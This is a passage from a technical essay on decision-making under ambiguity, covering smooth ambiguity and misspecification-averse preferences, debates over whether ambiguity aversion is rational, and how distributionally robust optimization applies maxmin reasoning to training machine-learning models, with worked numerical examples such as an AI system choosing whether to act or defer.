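In 2005, Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji proposed the smooth ambiguity model, which keeps a weight μ(*m*) on each model *m*, as a Bayesian does. It passes each model's expected utility through an increasing concave function φ, averages the results, and converts the average back into utility:

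*V*(*f*) = φ⁻¹(Σ μ(*m*) × φ(expected utility of *f* under *m*)).

If φ is a straight line, this is ordinary Bayesian averaging. A concave φ gives extra weight to models under which the act does badly.

Suppose that the system has one model in which conditions match training for certain and another in which they have certainly shifted, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. A common choice is φ(*t*) = −e^(−*t*/λ), which gives

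*V*(act) = −λ log(0.9 × e^(−10/λ) + 0.1 × e^(20/λ)).

This is the same expression as before, so acting is again worth about −0.7 when λ is 10 and 2.6 when λ is 15. Its limits are also similar. The rule approaches ambiguity neutrality as λ grows, and the value approaches the lowest expected utility under any model with positive weight as λ shrinks toward zero.

The two rules rank bets on Ellsberg's urn differently. If the multiplier form takes one third as its reference probability for each colour, it ranks red and black equally, because the two bets have the same payoffs and reference probabilities. Using it is equivalent to replacing the utility *u* with −e^(−*u*/λ), which only makes the player more averse to risk. The smooth model instead treats each possible composition of the urn as a model. Black's chance of winning varies across these models while red's stays the same, so a concave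 φ ranks red above black. It ranks "black or yellow" above "red or yellow" for the same reason.

The smooth model thus uses expected utility both for bets with known odds and for bets on which model is right, but with a different utility curve for each. *Misspecification Averse Preferences* (Maselli, 2025) derives a more general version from axioms of this kind, which need not satisfy even weak certainty independence. With φ(*t*) = log(*t* + 21), acting is worth 1.0 and the system defers. If every payoff rises by 10, acting is worth 14.9 against 12 for deferring, so the system acts. An exponential φ rules out such reversals.

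### Doubt about which model is right, and doubt about all of them

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, Hansen and Sargent distinguish uncertainty about how to weight several models from uncertainty about how a model's own probabilities are flawed. They call only the first "ambiguity", although both are ambiguity in Knight's broader sense. The smooth model represents only the first, because it uses each candidate model's expected utility as if it were correct.

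Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues propose a rule for someone who has a set *M* of well-motivated models, such as competing climate models, but fears that none of them is exactly right. With a Kullback-Leibler penalty, it is

*V*(*f*) = min over *m* in *M* of {min over all *p* of [Σ *p*(*s*) × *u*(*f*(*s*)) + λ D(*p*, *m*)]}.

The inner minimum allows for errors in each model, and the outer one selects the least favourable model. If λ is infinite, the inner minimum is the expected utility under *m*, and the rule reduces to maxmin over *M*. Someone who uses maxmin this way may seem very cautious, yet fully trusts the set of models. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also prove that certainty independence implies this full trust, so a rule that allows for misspecification can satisfy only the weaker axiom.

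The outer minimum follows from an axiom called caution, which requires choosing a sure payoff over an uncertain act unless the act is at least as good under every model, after allowing for that model's errors. The system in the example must therefore defer unless acting is worth at least 2 under every model. *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025) replaces the outer minimum with a weighted average. This rule, called average robust control, is neutral toward uncertainty about which model is right but still allows for the possibility that all of them are wrong.

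Three versions of the example separate the two doubts while keeping the average chance of a shift at 10%. In the first, the system has the two models described above, one putting the chance of a shift at 0% and the other at 100%. In the second, it has a single model in which one case in ten has shifted. In the third, it has two equally weighted models that put the chance of a shift at 2% and 18%. The table shows the value of acting in each version, with λ = 10 wherever a rule uses it.

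| Rule | Certain match or certain shift | One model, 10% | Two models, 2% and 18% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity-neutral | 7 (act) | 7 (act) | 7 (act) |
| Maxmin over the models | −20 (defer) | 7 (act) | 4.6 (act) |
| Smooth model | −0.7 (defer) | 7 (act) | 6.7 (act) |
| Average robust control | 7 (act) | −0.7 (defer) | 0.9 (defer) |
| Rule of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues | −20 (defer) | −0.7 (defer) | −4.9 (defer) |

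If one model puts the chance of a shift at 2% and the other at 18%, acting is better than deferring under both, so it makes little difference which is right. The danger is that both models understate the chance. Maxmin and the smooth model don't allow for this, so the system acts under either rule. Average robust control does, but it has no effect when each model is certain of the outcome, because the penalty then has no probability to shift between outcomes.

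Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also describe a rule that allows for both doubts by applying the smooth model's φ to the multiplier value of each model. If both steps use the exponential form with the same λ, the value of acting is

−λ log Σ μ(*m*) × Σ *m*(*s*) × e^(−*u*(*s*)/λ),

which is −0.7 in all three cases. This expression depends only on the average of the models, so a system that gives both doubts equal importance can apply the multiplier form directly to its posterior's mean distribution. It can then be cautious without keeping its models separate, but it can't tell one doubt from the other.

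Maselli gives axioms under which attitudes to ambiguity and to misspecification can vary independently. The framework assumes that enough information, such as an endless series of observations, would reveal which model fits best. Someone who knew the best model and was sure that the set of models contained the truth would face only risk, and would have no reason to depart from expected utility. Someone who still likes to hedge after learning the best model must therefore fear that even this model is wrong. Maselli measures this fear by the sure payoff that the person would accept in place of an uncertain act once the best model is known. The attitude to ambiguity depends on how the person combines these sure payoffs across models, so one person can be more afraid of misspecification than another but less averse to ambiguity.

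In one of Maselli's examples, adapted from earlier work by Ball and Kattwinkel, a seller knows only that the median buyer would pay $100. Under maxmin the best price is $100, because at least half of buyers will pay it, which guarantees average revenue of $50 per buyer. But if every buyer would in fact pay only $99.99, the seller sells nothing. A seller who fears misspecification charges less. In the simplest version, the penalty is λ times the average distance by which buyers' valuations have to move, and the best price is

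$100 × λ/(1 + λ).

At λ = 9, the seller charges $90. The guarantee falls to $45 per buyer, but it now holds even if the median is slightly off.

### An agent that adjusts its caution

In all these rules λ is fixed. Lanzani considers an agent who faces the same choice repeatedly and trusts its models less when they fit the data badly. It updates the weights on its models by Bayes' rule and chooses by average robust control. After *t* rounds, it sets

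1/λ = *L*/(*c* × *t*),

where *c* is a positive constant and *L* is a log-likelihood ratio. To compute *L*, the agent takes the log-probability that the best-fitting distribution from a much wider class gives to the data, and subtracts the log-probability under its own best model. If one of its models is true, *L*/*t* approaches zero and the agent becomes neutral. If none is true, *L*/*t* typically settles at the divergence between the truth and the closest model.

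Lanzani's simplest example is a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The agent may bet on heads or tails, winning or losing 1 each time, or stay out and receive 0. Its two models put the chance of heads at 90% and 40%. The 40% model is closer to the truth, with a divergence of 0.08, compared with 0.31 for the other. A Bayesian therefore comes to trust the 40% model, bets on tails, and loses an average of 0.2 per round for as long as the game continues.

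For Lanzani's agent, *L*/*t* approaches 0.081. With *c* at 0.1, 1/λ is about 0.81 and a bet on tails is worth −0.19 even under the 40% model, so the agent stays out. With *c* at 0.3, it trusts the model enough to keep betting on tails. The switch between staying out and betting comes at *c* = 0.2. Even the more cautious agent never discovers that heads is the profitable bet, because being more cautious doesn't add a better model to its set.

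Lanzani proves that a suitable *c* gives the agent two desirable properties in many decision problems. Its long-run average payoff is at least about as high as it could guarantee against the worst outcomes, and it loses almost nothing if its best model is nearly true. In some problems, an agent that adjusts its caution systematically faster or more slowly than *L*/*t* lacks at least one of these properties. But the result assumes that the same model fits best whatever the agent does, which excludes cases where each action provides information only about itself. The suitable *c* also varies between problems, so a developer would need to know something about the problem to choose it.

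Sometimes the agent eventually settles on one action. Lanzani identifies which actions it can settle on, depending on how well the models fit and how strongly the agent reacts to a bad fit.

| Models and reaction to bad fit | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|
| A model exactly predicts the action's results, and caution fades as the fit improves | Neutral best choice, given beliefs that match those results |
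| No model does, and 1/λ becomes negligible compared with *L*/*t* | Neutral best choice under the closest models |
| No model does, and 1/λ equals *L*/(*c* × *t*) | Average robust control based on the closest models |
| No model does, and 1/λ becomes far larger than *L*/*t* | Maxmin over all distributions that exclude what the models exclude |

The maxmin outcome can come from a statistical mistake. Suppose the agent divides *L* by the square root of *t* instead of by *t*, as if it expected small samples to match the true frequencies. After 10,000 tosses of the coin, *L*/*t* is about 0.08, but *L*/√*t* is about 8 and still growing, so the agent grows more pessimistic even though the amount of misspecification is fixed.

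The agent may also never settle on one policy. Lanzani describes a central bank that doesn't realize that an aggressive monetary policy makes inflation more variable. Under a conservative policy, its models fit well, so it becomes less cautious and tries the aggressive policy. Inflation then varies more than the models predict, so the bank becomes cautious again and returns to the conservative policy. An AI system that used this rule could alternate between acting and deferring if its models fit well only while it deferred.

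Reacting to a model's poor fit can reduce the harm from a wrong model or increase it. In another of Lanzani's examples, a taxpayer under a progressive tax assumes that each extra dollar is taxed at the average rate, and so works too much. The tax bills don't fit this assumption. As the taxpayer's doubt grows, earning more looks riskier, so the taxpayer works less, closer to the best amount.

The opposite happens to a buyer who doesn't realize that sellers with better goods ask for higher prices. This buyer bids too little, because higher bids would bring better goods as well as more sales. The buyer's model fits badly here too, but a bid of zero has a guaranteed payoff. Caution therefore pushes the buyer toward staying out of the market, which makes the original mistake worse.

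## Whether ambiguity aversion is rational

Caution helped Lanzani's taxpayer and hurt the buyer, but many Bayesians would object to it in both cases. In their view, a rational agent assigns one probability to each event, however weak the evidence, and maximizes expected utility. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, argue that the economists' theories of ambiguity aversion create more paradoxes than they resolve. The journal *Economics and Philosophy* published this critique in 2009 along with several replies.

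Al-Najjar and Weinstein take their test of rationality from Gilboa and Schmeidler, the founders of maxmin expected utility. A choice is rational if the person who made it doesn't regret it after seeing an analysis that adds no new information. People who rate an event as less likely than one of its special cases usually feel embarrassed when someone explains the mistake. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think that people who choose as Ellsberg's players did should feel the same once they see where those choices lead. Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, accepts the test but isn't embarrassed by these choices, and argues that the preferences behind them are rational by this test for anyone who still has them after thinking them over.

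### The sure-thing principle

Suppose two acts have the same consequences whenever a certain event occurs. The sure-thing principle, one of Savage's postulates, requires the preference between them to depend only on what happens when the event does not occur. Changing the shared consequences in the same way for both acts must therefore leave the preference unchanged.

In Ellsberg's urn, a bet on red and a bet on black both pay nothing if the ball is yellow. Raising that shared payoff to $100 turns them into bets on "red or yellow" and "black or yellow". Someone who prefers red to black must then prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow", but Ellsberg's players commonly chose the opposite.

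Al-Najjar and Weinstein make this look worse by spreading the choice over time. In a simple version of their example, a player first decides whether to pay a fee that makes yellow a winning colour. The player then learns whether the ball is yellow and, if it isn't, bets on red or black. Suppose the player uses maxmin, sticks to the plan that looked best at the start, and values every dollar equally. If the fee is $20, the best plan is to pay it and bet on black, which guarantees a two-in-three chance of $100. If the fee is $50, the best plan is to keep the money and bet on red. If the ball isn't yellow, the player faces the same two bets in both cases but chooses between them according to whether the fee was paid. Economists regard this as the sunk-cost fallacy.

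The sure-thing principle also matters to Bayesians because, as Siniscalchi explains, it lets them define updated preferences. To find out whether someone would prefer to bet on red or black after learning that the ball isn't yellow, one can offer them a choice beforehand between a bet on red and a bet on black that pay the same on yellow. The principle guarantees that their choice doesn't depend on the shared payoff. Without it, the choice could change with that payoff, so this method wouldn't define a single preference.

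Defenders of Ellsberg's players answer that the payoff on yellow does matter before the draw, because adding a win on yellow removes all the ambiguity from a bet on black and makes a bet on red ambiguous.

Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, admit that the principle seems "eminently rational" but deny that it always takes priority. Savage's axioms require beliefs to be consistent with each other, not with the evidence. A person who starts out certain that smoking is harmless can satisfy all the axioms and will never learn otherwise. Rational beliefs also need grounds, and sometimes the evidence provides no grounds for any particular probability.

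Gilboa and colleagues give the example of a health official who must decide whether to add a vaccine to the standard package for newborns. The vaccine prevents deaths from a virus but will cause some deaths itself, and nobody knows either probability. The official could pick two numbers and maximize expected utility, which would satisfy the axioms, but could not defend those numbers to bereaved parents. The usual alternatives are to keep the default practice or to plan for the worst case. Gilboa and colleagues concede that both are less than perfectly rational, and conclude that some problems have no perfectly rational solution.

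They also find the principle less compelling when the event it relies on is artificial. In another of Ellsberg's experiments, one urn holds 50 black and 50 red balls, and a second holds 100 in an unknown mix. The player chooses an urn and a colour. To show that preferring the known urn violates the principle, one has to imagine drawing from both urns and consider the event that the two balls differ in colour. But the player draws from only one urn, so never learns whether that event occurred. Many real decisions have the same feature, such as when a system defers and may never find out how acting would have turned out.

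These replies explain why a careful person might reject the principle, but they don't show that rejecting it leads to better results than picking a reasonable prior.

### Using a cautious prior instead

A Bayesian can be cautious without a special rule. In the act-or-defer example, acting is worth 30*w* − 20, where *w* is the weight on a match, and deferring is worth 2. A developer who worries about shifts could set *w* to 0.7, just low enough for a neutral system to defer.

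This works for any single decision with finitely many states and actions, if the ambiguity set *C* is closed and convex and the system can choose between actions at random. For each distribution *p* in *C*, let *g*(*p*) be the expected utility of the best available choice under *p*. A least favourable prior is a distribution *p*\* at which *g* is lowest. The minimax theorem of game theory implies that this lowest value equals *V*, the highest expected utility that any choice can guarantee over the set. If *f*\* is the maxmin choice, then

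*V* ≤ expected utility of *f*\* under *p*\* ≤ *g*(*p*\*) = *V*.

The first step holds because *f*\* guarantees *V*, and the second because no choice does better than *g*(*p*\*) under *p*\*. So *f*\* is also a best choice for a neutral agent whose only belief is *p*\*. For example, if the weight on a match lies between 0.8 and 1, the least favourable prior is 0.8, and both agents act.

The equivalence can fail when a system makes more than one decision, because the least favourable prior depends on the options. Suppose *w* may be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9, and the system can also buy, for 1, protection that pays back 5 if conditions have shifted. A maxmin system defers, because acting may be worth as little as 1, and declines the protection, because it may be worth as little as −0.5. For a neutral agent, deferring makes sense only if the chance of a shift is above 27%, and declining protection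 only if it is below 20%, so no single belief supports both choices. The system with *w* fixed at 0.7 also defers, but it buys the protection.

A Bayesian may see this as a fault in maxmin, because the system treats a shift as likely when it considers acting and as unlikely when it considers protection. A neutral agent would behave this way only if it believed that something picks the true distribution after seeing its choice. That belief is strange when conditions either have already shifted or haven't. But a maxmin agent doesn't need to believe it, because its rule lets it choose without settling on a belief.

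Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, goes further and argues that under ambiguity the prior behind a choice *should* change with the options. Suppose someone knows nothing about the colour of a ball and is paid according to how accurate their stated probabilities prove to be. They do best to say one half each when asked about red and not red, but one third each when asked about red, blue and any other colour. Their probability for red changes with the options even though they have learned nothing.

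Nehring accepts that this has an odd consequence. Suppose that one of three conditions, A, B or C, will hold, and the decision-maker knows nothing about which one. The payoffs are as follows.

| Option | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prepare for A | 3 | −2 | −2 |
| Prepare for B | −2 | 3 | −2 |
| Prepare for C | −2 | −2 | 3 |
| Commit to A | 5 | −5 | −5 |

If the first four options are available, they are symmetric across the three conditions, so each condition gets a weight of one third. Any preparation is then worth −1/3, and waiting is best.

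Now suppose the only options are to wait, prepare for A or commit to A, and all that matters is whether A holds. Compared with preparing for A, waiting loses 3 under A and gains 2 otherwise, while committing gains 2 under A and loses 3 otherwise. These payoffs are symmetric, so A and "not A" each get a weight of one half. Waiting and committing are then each worse than preparing by ½ on average, so preparing is best.

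The decision-maker thus ranks waiting above preparing for A in one situation and below it in the other, although the situations differ only in options that nobody takes. Nehring defends this by arguing that robustness is a feature of choosing an option from a particular menu, not of the option itself. Someone who insists on consistent choices across menus, and gives up the independence axiom instead, arrives at a form of maxmin, which Nehring calls only "semi-rational". Rankings that depend on unused options would make a system hard for developers to test.

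### Elga's two bets

In 2010 the philosopher Adam Elga argued that rational agents must have sharp probabilities, meaning a single number for each event. He imagined an agent that knows it will be offered two bets, one right after the other. Bet A loses $10 if some event happens and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B reverses these payoffs. Taking both guarantees a $5 gain, so it seems irrational to reject both.

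If the event has probability *p*, bet A is worth 15 − 25*p* dollars and bet B is worth 25*p* − 10 dollars. An agent with a single probability rejects A only if *p* is at least 60% and B only if *p* is at most 40%, so it never rejects both. A maxmin agent that considers any probability from 30% to 70% possible and judges each bet in isolation values each at −$2.50, so it rejects both.

An agent that plans ahead avoids this. Once it has accepted A, accepting B turns an uncertain position into a sure gain, so it will accept B. It foresees this and accepts A too. Elga objected to replies that make the second decision depend on the first. For an agent that cares only about money, bet B has the same stakes whether the agent has just rejected A or was never offered it. The philosophers Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele replied in 2014 that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that agents with sets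 of probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. The maxmin agent above supports their view, because it takes both bets without any special rule about the past, provided it knows that the second offer is coming.

### Suspicion of the other party

Ellsberg's players may have avoided the unknown colours because someone who offers a bet often knows more about it than the person who accepts. Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest that people develop habits suited to such situations and then misapply them in experiments, where nobody is manipulating the odds.

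A Bayesian can model this suspicion. Suppose a player thinks there is a 20% chance that the organizer has removed the ambiguous colour in whichever bet the player takes, and otherwise gives that colour a probability of one third. A bet on black then wins with probability 0.8 × 1/3, or about 27%, compared with 33% for red. A bet on "red or yellow" wins with probability 1/3 + 0.8 × 1/3, or 60%, compared with 67% for "black or yellow". The player therefore makes both of Ellsberg's choices while maximizing expected utility. The earlier contradiction doesn't arise, because the contents of the urn depend on the bet.

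This explanation predicts that the aversion should disappear when manipulation is impossible, for instance when the player tosses a coin to choose between black and yellow after the urn is sealed. Al-Najjar and Weinstein similarly consider ambiguity aversion sensible when an opponent can influence the odds and a mistake when nobody can.

Some cases for caution involve no opponent. The virus in the vaccine example has no strategy, and nobody chose Hurricane Lee's strength after seeing the forecast, so if caution is right in these cases, suspicion of an opponent can't be the reason. A Bayesian could justify caution by pointing to how bad deaths would be, but that alone doesn't tell the official what to do when either choice may lead to deaths.

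### Evidence that widens the set

More evidence normally makes a Bayesian's probabilities more definite on average. But if an agent uses a set of probabilities, new evidence can widen their range whatever the evidence turns out to be, an effect called dilation.

Suppose that someone tosses a fair coin and draws a ball whose chance of being black, *b*, could be anything from 10% to 90%. An assistant sees both and reports "match" if the result is heads and black, or tails and not black. Otherwise the assistant reports "no match". The chance of a match is ½*b* + ½(1 − *b*) = ½, whatever *b* is. By Bayes' rule,

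P(heads | match) = ½*b*/½ = *b*, and P(heads | no match) = 1 − *b*.

Before the report, the probability of heads was exactly 50%. After either report, it could be anything from 10% to 90%.

Dilation can make a person avoid free information. A ticket that pays $100 on heads is worth $50 before the report. After either report, a maxmin player values it at only $10 and would accept an offer of $40. A player who foresees this offer would pay up to $10 not to hear the report. An ambiguity-neutral Bayesian would never pay to avoid information they could simply ignore.

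Al-Najjar and Weinstein describe a player who could bet on "black or yellow" in a draw from Ellsberg's urn and who refuses to learn whether the ball is yellow. If the player learned that it wasn't, he would switch to red, because he would think that red had a chance of at least one third and that black might have none. Al-Najjar and Weinstein call this refusal "information aversion" and regard it as absurd.

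Siniscalchi replies that the player gives up information in return for commitment. Before the draw, the player wants to bet on black if the ball is not yellow, but knows that this preference will change. If the player could commit to a plan in advance, the information could do no harm.

Siniscalchi separates the two effects with a modified example. The prize is $100, and a player who learns nothing must choose between "red or yellow" and "black". The better of these guarantees a one-in-three chance. A player who can commit and will learn whether the ball is yellow plans to bet on yellow if it is and on black if it isn't, which guarantees a two-in-three chance. Without commitment, the player will switch to red when the ball isn't yellow, and the guarantee falls back to one in three, so the inability to commit cancels out the value of the information.

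Al-Najjar and Weinstein find this comparison with commitment problems too generous. They argue that a smoker who throws away cigarettes is resisting a physical craving, whereas people choose their decision models and can revise them. Siniscalchi sees no principled difference between the two cases, since both kinds of preference come from processes in the brain and the person has already had the chance to reconsider.

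An agent that holds a set of probabilities must also decide how to update it. Heyen (2017), in *Ambiguity Aversion under Maximum Likelihood Updating*, describes two urns, each containing one black ball, one white ball and a third that is either black or white. A fair coin determined the third ball in the first urn, and nobody knows what determined it in the second. Before any draws, a maxmin player who considers every probability possible for the second urn's third ball prefers to bet on black from the first urn, where the chance is 50%, rather than from the second, where it could be as low as 33%.

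The player then draws one black ball from each urn and puts it back. In the first urn, the chance of black on the next draw rises to 5/9, or about 56%. For the second urn, the player discards any prior that gave the draw less than 80% of the probability that the best-fitting prior gave it, and updates the rest by Bayes' rule. The remaining posteriors put the chance that the third ball is black between 75% and 100%, so the guaranteed chance of drawing black is

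3/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 1/3 = 7/12, or about 58%.

The player now prefers the urn they know less about, after seeing the same evidence from both.

Updating every prior avoids this reversal but creates another problem here. The set includes a prior that assigns probability 1 to the third ball being white, and no number of draws can change that probability. Even after a thousand draws that were mostly black, the guaranteed chance would still be 33%. Leaving out the extreme priors would let the set narrow, but someone would have to decide which priors are too extreme to include.

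### Choosing the set

Gilboa and colleagues object to priors mainly because they can be arbitrary. They ask for the probability that all "cydophines" are "abordites", two words they made up. Someone could choose one half because it seems neutral, or get one quarter by treating four possibilities as equally likely: the first class is part of the second, the second is part of the first, they don't overlap, or they are logically independent.

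Nehring argues that an arbitrary prior is not harmless, even when nothing favours one probability over another. The argument uses a version of Pascal's wager in which many rival gods each demand exclusive loyalty.

| Choice | The god of that faith exists | A rival god exists | No god exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow one faith | 9 | −11 | −1 |
| Live without faith | −10 | −10 | 0 |

Following a faith is better than living without one only if its god has more than a 5% chance of existing. Suppose there are 25 faiths and the evidence for each is the same. A prior that gives one of them 6% would justify following it, but the same reasoning would justify giving 6% to each of the others, for a total of 150%. Choosing a faith at random has an expected value of −10.2 if one of the gods exists and −1 if none does, which in both cases is worse than living without faith.

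The example counts against an arbitrary prior, but not every prior. A Bayesian who gives all 25 gods the same probability can give each at most 4%, and also chooses to live without faith.

An ambiguity set can be just as arbitrary as a neutral system's single weight. In the act-or-defer example, a maxmin system whose weights on a match range from 0.72 to 0.95 defers, because acting may be worth only 1.6. If the range starts at 0.75, acting is worth at least 2.5 and the system acts. The lower end of the range determines the choice, as the single weight does for a neutral system, and may be equally hard to justify.

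Sometimes, as with Ellsberg's urn, the limits can be justified even though no single number can. The exact limits also matter only when they are close to the point where the decision changes. Nehring adds that including a distribution requires serious doubt, not just a lack of evidence. This rule keeps the set smaller than the data alone would, but judging which doubts are serious is about as subjective as choosing a prior.

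A set of distributions that is too wide can defeat its own purpose, because the cautious option also has a worst case, as stopping did for the robotaxi. Suppose the system defers to a person who might not respond, an outcome valued at −25. If the set includes every distribution, the system compares worst cases of −20 for acting and −25 for deferring, so it acts even if the person almost always responds and conditions have almost certainly shifted.

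A rule with a default option, as in Gilboa and colleagues' vaccine example, works differently, because the system keeps to the default unless the alternative is better under every distribution in the set. If the default is to defer, the system with the very wide set defers. Under the same rule, a government would stay at peace when experts can't agree whether another country is building nuclear weapons. Al-Najjar and Weinstein explicitly exclude this family of rules from their critique. But the result depends heavily on the choice of default, and with a wide enough set the system would almost never depart from it.

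### Which objections apply to engineered systems

The sure-thing principle and the requirement of sharp probabilities are standards for an ideal reasoner. A developer has reason to care about them only when violating them leads to worse results. A system that sorts unrelated images, for example, may never make the linked choices in which a violation would worsen its results.

Elga's bets, though, may be a bigger problem for machines than for people. A person can usually consider two offers together, but a company may run thousands of copies of a system that each handle one case. If a thousand copies receive bet A and a thousand receive bet B on the same event, maxmin copies that judge each bet in isolation reject them all, and the company misses a guaranteed $5,000. The developer could avoid this by applying the rule to the total payoff across all copies, if someone can work out how their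 outcomes are related.

Aversion to information is easier to fix in a machine because a developer can write a plan into the software, whereas Siniscalchi's player can't commit to one. The plan has to cover whatever the system might learn, and the system may have to carry out steps that look wrong under its updated set of probability distributions.

For many systems, the hardest objection to answer is that a cautious prior would be enough. If the only decision is whether to defer, a threshold on the estimated probability can produce the same choices as maxmin and is easier to test. An ambiguity set is more useful when several decisions rely on the same estimates, such as whether to act and whether to buy protection, and an error in either direction could be harmful.

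Suspicion is relevant wherever someone can study a system and then choose its inputs, as spammers and hackers do. Because these opponents are real, Bayesians and their critics can agree that caution is reasonable.

The arbitrariness of the set of probability distributions is a bigger problem for developers than for philosophers, because developers have to specify the set numerically, while philosophers can leave the limits of reasonable belief vague. Ambiguity aversion in machines is therefore hard to defend unless developers can find workable ways to choose the set.

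## Training models against a set of distributions

Developers already specify ambiguity sets numerically in distributionally robust optimization, which applies maxmin choice to the training of a model. The developer picks a set *C* of data distributions and looks for the parameters θ that solve

min over θ of {max over *p* in *C* of Σ_z *p*(*z*) × loss(θ, *z*)}.

Bariletto and colleagues equate this objective with Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, with loss in place of utility. They also match a softer version, which replaces the hard limits of the set with a penalty, to variational preferences. If *C* contains only the empirical distribution, the objective is ordinary empirical risk minimization.

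*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the method to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock a shopkeeper should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand.

A developer can use a worst-case objective without being ambiguity-averse. Let *C* contain every reweighting of the sample in which no example counts for more than ten times its original share. The worst of these puts all the weight on the tenth of the examples with the highest losses, so the objective is the average loss over that tenth. A developer who knew the distribution exactly but disliked bad outcomes could minimize the same average. Kuhn and colleagues describe a general theorem that represents a large family of risk-averse criteria as worst-case averages over sets of distributions.

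### Two groups of data

Suppose a hospital's system reads scans from two machines. The main scanner produces 95% of the training data and an older one produces 5%. The developer can choose between two models.

| Model | Loss on main scanner | Loss on older scanner | Average loss | Worst-group loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.125 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.146 | 0.25 |

Ordinary training chooses model A, which has the lower average loss. *FinRegQA-EU* (2026), a paper on question answering about financial regulation, describes group distributionally robust optimization, which uses all mixtures of the known groups as its ambiguity set. If the older scanner's share is *s*, model A has an expected loss of 0.10 + 0.50*s* and model B has 0.14 + 0.11*s*. Both losses are highest when *s* is 1, so the worst mixture for either model is a single group, the older scanner. This method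 chooses model B because its loss there is 0.25, compared with 0.60 for model A.

The two models do equally well when *s* is about 10.3%. While the share stays at 5%, model B does worse by 0.02 per scan. If the main scanner breaks down and the share rises to 50%, model B does better by 0.155 per scan. An ambiguity-neutral developer who expected the share to average more than 10.3% would also choose model B, so choosing it doesn't require ambiguity aversion.

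Worst-group training can also make very poor trade-offs. It would select a third model, with a loss of 0.24 on both scanners, over model B, even though the third model's loss is 0.10 higher on the main scanner and only 0.01 lower on the older one. A narrower set of distributions avoids this. If the developer knows that the older scanner's share can't exceed 20%, the worst-case losses are 0.20 for model A, 0.162 for model B and 0.24 for the third model, so training against this set would select model B.

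With a neural network, the developer can't list all the models in a table, so training alternates between lowering the weighted loss and raising the weights of the groups with high losses. A common update multiplies each group's weight by e^loss and rescales. Starting from equal weights, one update under model A's losses gives the older scanner 62% of the weight.

### What the sets contain

Group mixtures are one of four common types of ambiguity set, and they differ in which shifts they can represent.

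| Ambiguity set | What it contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Moment constraints | Every distribution with the stated mean and variance | Any change in the mean or variance |
| Kullback-Leibler ball around the sample | Moderate reweightings of the training examples | Any input absent from the sample |
| Wasserstein ball around the sample | Small displacements of the examples, including to new inputs | Large displacements of many examples |
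| Mixtures of known groups | Any share for each group | New groups, and changes within a group |

Moment sets can include distributions that the data rule out. For example, a shop's daily demand might have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 2. A demand of 49.8 on 100 days out of 101 and 70 on the remaining day has exactly the same mean and standard deviation. Past sales could easily show that demand doesn't behave like this, but a set defined only by the two moments still includes this distribution. Kuhn and colleagues explain that this weakness led researchers to build sets around a reference distribution, with a radius that the developer can adjust.

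One way to measure distance from the reference *q* is a divergence of the form

D(*p*, *q*) = Σ_z *q*(*z*) × φ(*p*(*z*)/*q*(*z*)).

*Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) gives φ(*t*) = *t* log *t* for the Kullback-Leibler divergence and φ(*t*) = (*t* − 1)² for the chi-squared divergence. If the older scanner's share rises from 5% to 20% and nothing else changes, the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old one is 0.14, so a ball of that radius around the old distribution just includes the new one.

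Like the multiplier form, a Kullback-Leibler ball can't account for an outcome that the reference gives zero probability. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) offers this as a reason to use another distance. No distribution in such a ball around the blood-test startup's sample would have included healthy older men, however large the radius.

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability has to travel to turn one into the other. A ball around the distribution of the hospital's scans therefore includes distributions of slightly blurred versions of them. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) notes that a ball of radius zero contains only the sample distribution. Once the radius reaches the greatest distance between any two possible examples, the ball also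 includes distributions that put all the probability on the single worst example.

Which distributions the set includes depends on how the developer measures distance between examples. Measured pixel by pixel, a picture of a street at night is far from one of the same street by day, so a ball wide enough to include the night picture also includes many meaningless images. *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) raises the concern that Wasserstein sets may guard against the wrong distributions and lead to overly cautious choices.

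They can also fail to change the choice at all. Suppose a shop loses *h* for each unsold item and a larger amount *b* for each customer it turns away. Under the worst distribution within a radius *r*, a tiny amount of probability moves to an enormous demand, where every further unit adds *b* to the loss whatever the shop ordered. The worst-case loss is then

average loss + *b* × *r*

for every order size. The last term doesn't depend on the order, so the shop orders what it would have ordered anyway. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, mention this result when explaining why their own simulations use a more restricted set.

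In other cases the extra term is a familiar penalty. In logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no label, moving an input by one unit can raise the loss by at most the length of the coefficient vector, ‖θ‖. If inputs can move anywhere but labels stay fixed, the worst-case loss is the average loss plus *r* × ‖θ‖. *Doubly Robust Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2017) lists regularized logistic regression, support vector machines and the square-root LASSO among the methods that exactly match a robust problem. Many developers therefore already train against small ambiguity sets without having heard of them. But the ridge penalty can also come from ambiguity-neutral averaging, so a penalty on coefficients doesn't show whether a developer is averse to ambiguity or neutral toward it.

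### A smoother criterion

Bariletto and Ho replace the worst case with a version of the smooth ambiguity model. They draw many candidate distributions *p* from a Dirichlet process posterior, work out the model's expected loss under each, pass it through an increasing convex function φ, and minimize the average:

*V*(θ) = average over *p* of φ(expected loss of θ under *p*), with φ(*t*) = β*e*^(*t*/β) − β.

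The function is convex rather than concave because the learner minimizes loss instead of maximizing utility. The constant β plays the same role as λ in the exponential form of the smooth model, so a larger β means less caution. During training, φ gives more influence to the candidate distributions under which the model currently does badly.

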